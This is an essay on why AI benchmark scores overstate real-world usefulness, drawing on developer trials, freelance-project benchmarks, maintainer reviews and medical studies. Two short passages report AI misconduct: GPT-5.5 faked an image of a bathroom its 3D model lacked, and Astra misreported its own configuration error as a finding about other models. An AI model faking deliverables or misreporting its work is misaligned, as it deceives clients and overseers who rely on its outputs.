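Small improvements are already hard to detect. If a change raises a model's success rate from 50% to 52%, a developer would need to test the old and new versions on about 9,800 problems each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Using the same problems for both versions reduces that number, but FrontierMath's Tier 4 has only 41 private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores on them of 88% for Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, a difference of about five problems.

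Benchmark scores get harder to trust as models overtake the people who write the answers. If experts are wrong about 5% of the questions, a model that is always right scores 95%, while a model that matches all the experts' answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%. A developer who trains on that score, or uses it to choose between new versions, will end up with the worse model.

Games and formal proofs avoid this problem, since people can rank superhuman chess programs by having them play each other, and a proof checker can verify proofs at any level of difficulty. But each of these tests covers one narrow field. Real-world results can be used to grade work in any field, though they are often slow to arrive.

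A shortage of good tests is therefore also a shortage of feedback. If developers had a test that reliably identified superhuman medical judgement, they could also use it to train a model to have that judgement. Without such tests, developers can improve models quickly only in fields where they can measure improvement. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration possible.

This doesn't prove that progress will stop near human level. General ability could still improve as developers improve models on many narrow tests. Developers can also now use AI to help check the tests. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro relied heavily on AI agents, and the company says the kinds of flaws it found used to be too costly to find on this scale.

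Designing a good test seems harder than finding faults in one. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A single experiment can't show how long this weakness will last. But people still have to supply the tests, so anyone who forecasts that AI will quickly take over its own improvement should explain when that will change.

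### Better tests and what they cost

Writing new problems for each round of testing is the simplest protection against leaks. Scientific American describes a mathematics test that works this way. But the difficulty can vary between rounds, so organisers have to retest old models to tell whether a higher score means progress. They also need experts to write the problems every time.

Unsolved problems have no known answers to leak into training data, and they can test abilities beyond human level. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a set of 68 that Epoch announced in September 2026, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open that August. But a model may solve none of them for a long time, so its developer learns almost nothing about whether it is improving. A problem may also have a solution in a forgotten paper, or turn out to be easy once someone works on it seriously.

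Experts can write private tasks based on their own jobs and grade the results by hand. OpenAI does this with GDPval, a test of professional work, and admits that the approach takes a lot of resources. Graders may also fail to recognise work better than their own.

METR could measure longer horizons with longer tasks, but people have to complete those tasks first. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 160 hours each, about a month of full-time work, and had three people complete every task, the work would take 9,600 skilled hours and cost about $1.4 million at $150 an hour. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months, and METR would need a new set of longer tasks.

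METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the agent produces more improvement for the money. Because the metric is based on the size of an improvement, it has no perfect score after which further gains can't be measured.

In the first trial, METR's NanoGPT experiment, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The experiment covers only one task, and the human side of the comparison is uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of how long people had worked.

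METR is also broadening its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT contest and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Such tests are closer to real research, but they rely more on human judgement and are harder to summarise in a single trend line.

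### What the gains do show

The effects of faulty tests and harness changes are far too small to explain all of the recent progress. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026. Astra has since scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in the year, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June. Epoch AI's corrections account for some of that rise, but Opus 4.5 would have scored less than 40% even if it had also solved all 12 of the corrected problems.

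Astra's results are also some evidence that AI can learn from little experience. According to ARC Prize, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and about half as many on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public, and Astra had the advantage of enormous pretraining. Still, it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without thousands of attempts, which supports Davidson's view that models could learn new skills from their input. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they can't show whether a model would learn as quickly in a hospital or a factory.

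Mathematicians are using these abilities in their research. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

Progress is uneven even among fields that are easy to test. In Epoch AI's September figures, Astra led the overall Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It also set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. The gap is likely to be wider for skills that are hard to grade. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, while their performance on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially. A forecast that relies on AI choosing good research directions therefore needs evidence about that skill, because a rising coding score doesn't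 provide it.

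## Comparing benchmark gains with results in use

A higher benchmark score helps someone only if it leads to a result they wanted, such as a working program or a correct diagnosis. For that to happen, the AI's work has to be good enough to accept, save people time, and reach users as a finished product. Researchers have measured most of these steps in software, where records are plentiful, and a few in other fields.

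### Whether passing code is good enough to accept

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade fixes, but in a real project a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, decides whether to accept them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes to three of the benchmark's projects. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix.

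On average, the models passed the tests on 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have accepted their fixes for only about 21%. That comparison is too harsh on the models, because the maintainers also rejected about a third of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had used. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human fixes. After this correction, the average acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed.

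Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem. These faults are separate from the faulty tests that OpenAI found in the benchmark, since a fix can pass a sound test and still be too messy to keep. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a fix after the maintainer objects. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

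For a forecast, the size of the gap between test scores and usefulness matters less than whether it is growing. If maintainers always rejected half of the work that passed the tests, the amount of acceptable work would still double whenever the score doubled. METR found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it counted only models that were the best at their release. There is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate usefulness, but very little evidence that the gap is growing.

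### Whether AI can finish a whole paid job

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 complete freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three trained reviewers vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

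When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on 10 November with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The best score has doubled about every three months, but that can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

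The organisers also changed the harness during this period. At launch each agent had a budget of $30 per project. By July the budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Each agent also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The published scores don't show how much of the rise to 15.8% came from these changes. The later jump from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 is harder to attribute to the harness, unless the organisers changed it again.

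Even if 41.3% of its results are acceptable, the agent may not save a client money. If every attempt cost the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $360, plus the cost of checking which results were acceptable. That is more than the median project price, though less than the average of $633. A client with a reliable and cheap way to check the work could profit from giving the agent the large projects first.

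Checking a model's work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and tuned it to match human ratings of older models. The judge then put the success rate of GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and that of Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human reviewers put them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models well but greatly exaggerated their progress. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't show. Spotting the fake required opening the 3D file, which a judge that is bad at using such software won't do reliably.

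The RLI results also undermine a common reading of METR's time horizons, because a model's success rate on RLI projects doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Agents finish in minutes some jobs that would take a person hours, yet can't transcribe a short piece of music. So even if we know that a model can handle 16-hour programming tasks, we can't tell which 16-hour design jobs it can do.

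The Remote Labor Index (RLI) leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour, or results that take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on the RLI and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they warned that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

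Hiring data could show whether clients act on these abilities. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelancers is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients may be buying new kinds of human work along with AI. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and these findings don't show what happened to freelancers whose old work disappeared.

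### Whether skilled people get faster

METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

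Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The maintainer review offers a partial explanation for the slowdown. The best models of early 2025 could pass 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, but if half of the passing work needed repair, someone had to find and fix the faults.

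In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR did not trust these figures, mainly because developers who relied on AI were avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

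This kind of selection can hide much of the time AI saves. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save an hour on each of four tasks and 12 minutes on each of the other six, for a total of 5.2 hours out of 20, or 26%. If she withholds the four tasks where AI helps most from the trial, it measures a saving of only 10%.

The true speed-up in early 2026 was therefore probably larger than METR measured, but we can't tell from the trial how much larger. Surveys aren't a reliable substitute, since developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A fair comparison group also gets harder to find as people depend more on AI.

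### Whether more output reaches users

Researchers who use project records don't have to persuade anyone to work without AI. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that merged work per developer had about doubled with AI. Merged code has at least entered the project, so the amount merged is much better evidence of productivity than the number of lines a model writes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

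An elasticity expresses how much of the extra activity got through. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. For changes as large as these, the calculation uses logarithms:

elasticity = ln(1.30)/ln(2.80) ≈ 0.25

Each extra 1% of coding activity went with about 0.25% more releases. If that relationship stayed the same, developers would need about 15 times as much activity to double their releases. These figures are rough because they assume that activity rose by 180%, which is the top of a range. If activity had typically risen by only 90%, each extra 1% would have gone with about 0.41% more releases.

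Amdahl's law offers another reading of the same numbers. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times faster but left everything else in a release at its old speed. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had originally taken 36% of the time and everything else 64%. The two readings agree about the past but give different forecasts:

| Coding activity compared with no AI | Releases, constant elasticity of 0.25 | Releases, Amdahl's law |
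|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |

If Amdahl's law describes the situation better, speeding up coding further will add almost nothing, and more gains will have to come from faster design, testing and decisions about what to release. Release data from the next few years should show which column is more accurate.

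The two studies together also suggest that more of the gain may be lost after code is merged than before. If they described the same developers, a 2.8-fold rise in activity would produce twice as much merged code but only 1.3 times as many releases. The studies used different data, so this is only a reason to look more closely at the steps after merging.

Releases and downloads are both imperfect measures of value. A release may contain more improvements than it used to, and a company may use AI to write private tools that don't appear in public records. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. For example, an excellent new photo editor could mostly take users from existing ones.

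### Results outside software

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

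A model can score 65% on a benchmark and still rarely produce usable work. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and the client needs all of them met. A model that meets each one 65% of the time produces acceptable work in 1.3% of attempts. At 90% per requirement, it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 97%, in 74%. Real requirements aren't independent, so the change would be less abrupt, but usefulness can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

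Different tasks cross that point at different times, which may be why overall progress looks smoother. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that most progress was broad and continuous, with little evidence of sudden jumps in AI's abilities in narrow groups of tasks.

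Physical work involves obstacles that text tests don't measure. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Models already did well on biology benchmarks, yet only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

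The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

Newer models seem to help experts much more, at least with planning. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from a test in which teams had 16 hours to plan projects with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. The test did not include trying the plans in a laboratory.

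In medicine, a model can identify a condition correctly on its own and still fail to help the person using it. Bean and colleagues published a trial of medical advice in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, with 1,298 British adults and ten invented medical situations. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they normally would. Users left out important symptoms, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Neither medical exams nor tests with simulated patients had predicted the problem.

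Results were better when clinicians used AI within their clinic's normal software. In 2025 Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool reviewed the notes and warned clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models in the British trial, so how people used the model probably mattered a great deal. The study didn't establish that patients recovered better.

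### Cases where use kept pace with scores

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In 2026 its developers used AI to port it from one programming language to another, a job that teams often put off because it takes a long time and adds no new features. Anthropic owns Bun and so had a strong interest in the project's success, but the port produced a large working program rather than a test score.

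This job suited AI unusually well for two reasons. The old program was an exact specification, since the new one had to do the same thing in every situation. Bun also had a full test suite, so the AI could check each part and try again after a mistake without waiting for a person. Bun's developers had already made the difficult decisions about what it should do and spent years writing the tests.

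Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims other successes of this kind. The company says the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. The models had a proof that mathematicians already accept as their specification, and could test their work with a proof checker.

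These conditions are common enough to matter economically, because companies have a lot of old software they want to replace. They are much less common in research, where checking a single idea may take an expensive training run.

A job doesn't always need a formal specification. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A person can check a simple chart at a glance, so an occasional failure does little harm.

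### How old the evidence is

Careful trials take a long time to run and publish, so they often describe models that most people have stopped using.

| Study | Newest models tested | Approximate age in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British medical trial | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 2.5 years |
| Nairobi clinics | GPT-4o | 2.5 years |
| METR's first developer trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 months |
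| Laboratory trial with novices | Mid-2025 models | 17 months |
| Maintainer review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| METR's second developer trial | Tools of late 2025 and early 2026 | 9 months or more |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Less than a month |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5.2 | Less than a month |

The studies by He and by Demirer cover whatever tools developers were using at the time, so their results average over older and newer models. Neither can include anything released after the summer of 2026.

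Disappointing results from 2025 are weak evidence about what current models can do, because agents have improved so much since then. At the time of the laboratory study of novices, the best agents could finish about one freelance project in 40, and Fable 5.2 now finishes about two in five. The 2025 results are better evidence about problems that a stronger model doesn't automatically solve, such as a patient forgetting to mention a symptom.

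### Why use lags behind scores

Unreliability explains the low scores in the controlled tests better than anything else. Every agent in the RLI gets the full brief, and its score doesn't depend on anyone adopting it, yet the best one still fails on most of the projects. Unreliability also makes the correct results less useful, because a person who can't tell which results are wrong has to check them all. If unreliability is the main reason use lags behind benchmark gains, use should catch up quickly once models fail rarely enough for people to check only a sample.

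A benchmark problem contains most of the information needed to solve it, but work at a company also depends on things employees have learned on the job, such as what the client disliked last time and why the team abandoned an earlier design. Missing context of this kind probably explains some of the maintainers' rejections, since the models had little chance to learn each project's conventions. It would also help explain why Fable 5.2 does well on self-contained freelance jobs but still falls short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Access to a company's records and continual learning would both help models acquire this context.

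If people have to approve everything AI produces, output can't grow much faster than they can read. Anthropic has reported this problem with its own code. Human review plausibly explains why extra coding produces so few extra releases, but it doesn't explain failures on the RLI, where reviewers have as much time as they need. The limit may also be temporary, because companies could let AI approve low-risk changes. They should test that first, since the RLI's AI judge was too generous.

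Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But using AI is very different from reorganising work around it. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey in which 78% of firms said they used AI. Their executives estimated that it had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years, and they expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three.

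Adoption figures depend heavily on which firms researchers ask and what counts as use. A World Bank survey, which Orrell also summarises, estimates that 42.7% of American firms and 23.4% of formal Indian firms use AI. Slow adoption can explain why AI has had little effect on the whole economy, but not why it helped the novices in the laboratory so little, since they had access to the models. Slow adoption also matters least for the fast scenario, because AI companies adopt their own models first.

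### Data that would separate the explanations

The same gap can come from all four causes, so researchers need to change one of them at a time:

- **Reliability.** Give old and new models the same real tasks, with the same information and the same reviewers. If the amount of finished work rises as failures fall, reliability was holding it back.
- **Context.** Give a skilled outsider exactly the files and instructions that the model receives. If the outsider fails in the same way as the model, the missing information is to blame. Then give both of them access to the team's records and see how much each improves.
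- **Review.** Record how long each piece of work spends waiting for a person. A company could also give some teams extra reviewers and others extra AI agents, and compare how much each group releases.
- **Adoption.** Compare firms that adopted the same tool at different times, and count finished products or satisfied customers instead of the number of employees who log in. If early adopters gain a lot, the rest of the economy may simply need time.

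AI companies could do much of the work of comparing benchmark gains with results in use from records they already hold. They know when an agent started a task, how often a person intervened, how long the result waited for approval and whether anyone used it. Publishing this data for a fixed set of tasks with each new model would help far more in predicting progress over the next year than another record benchmark score.
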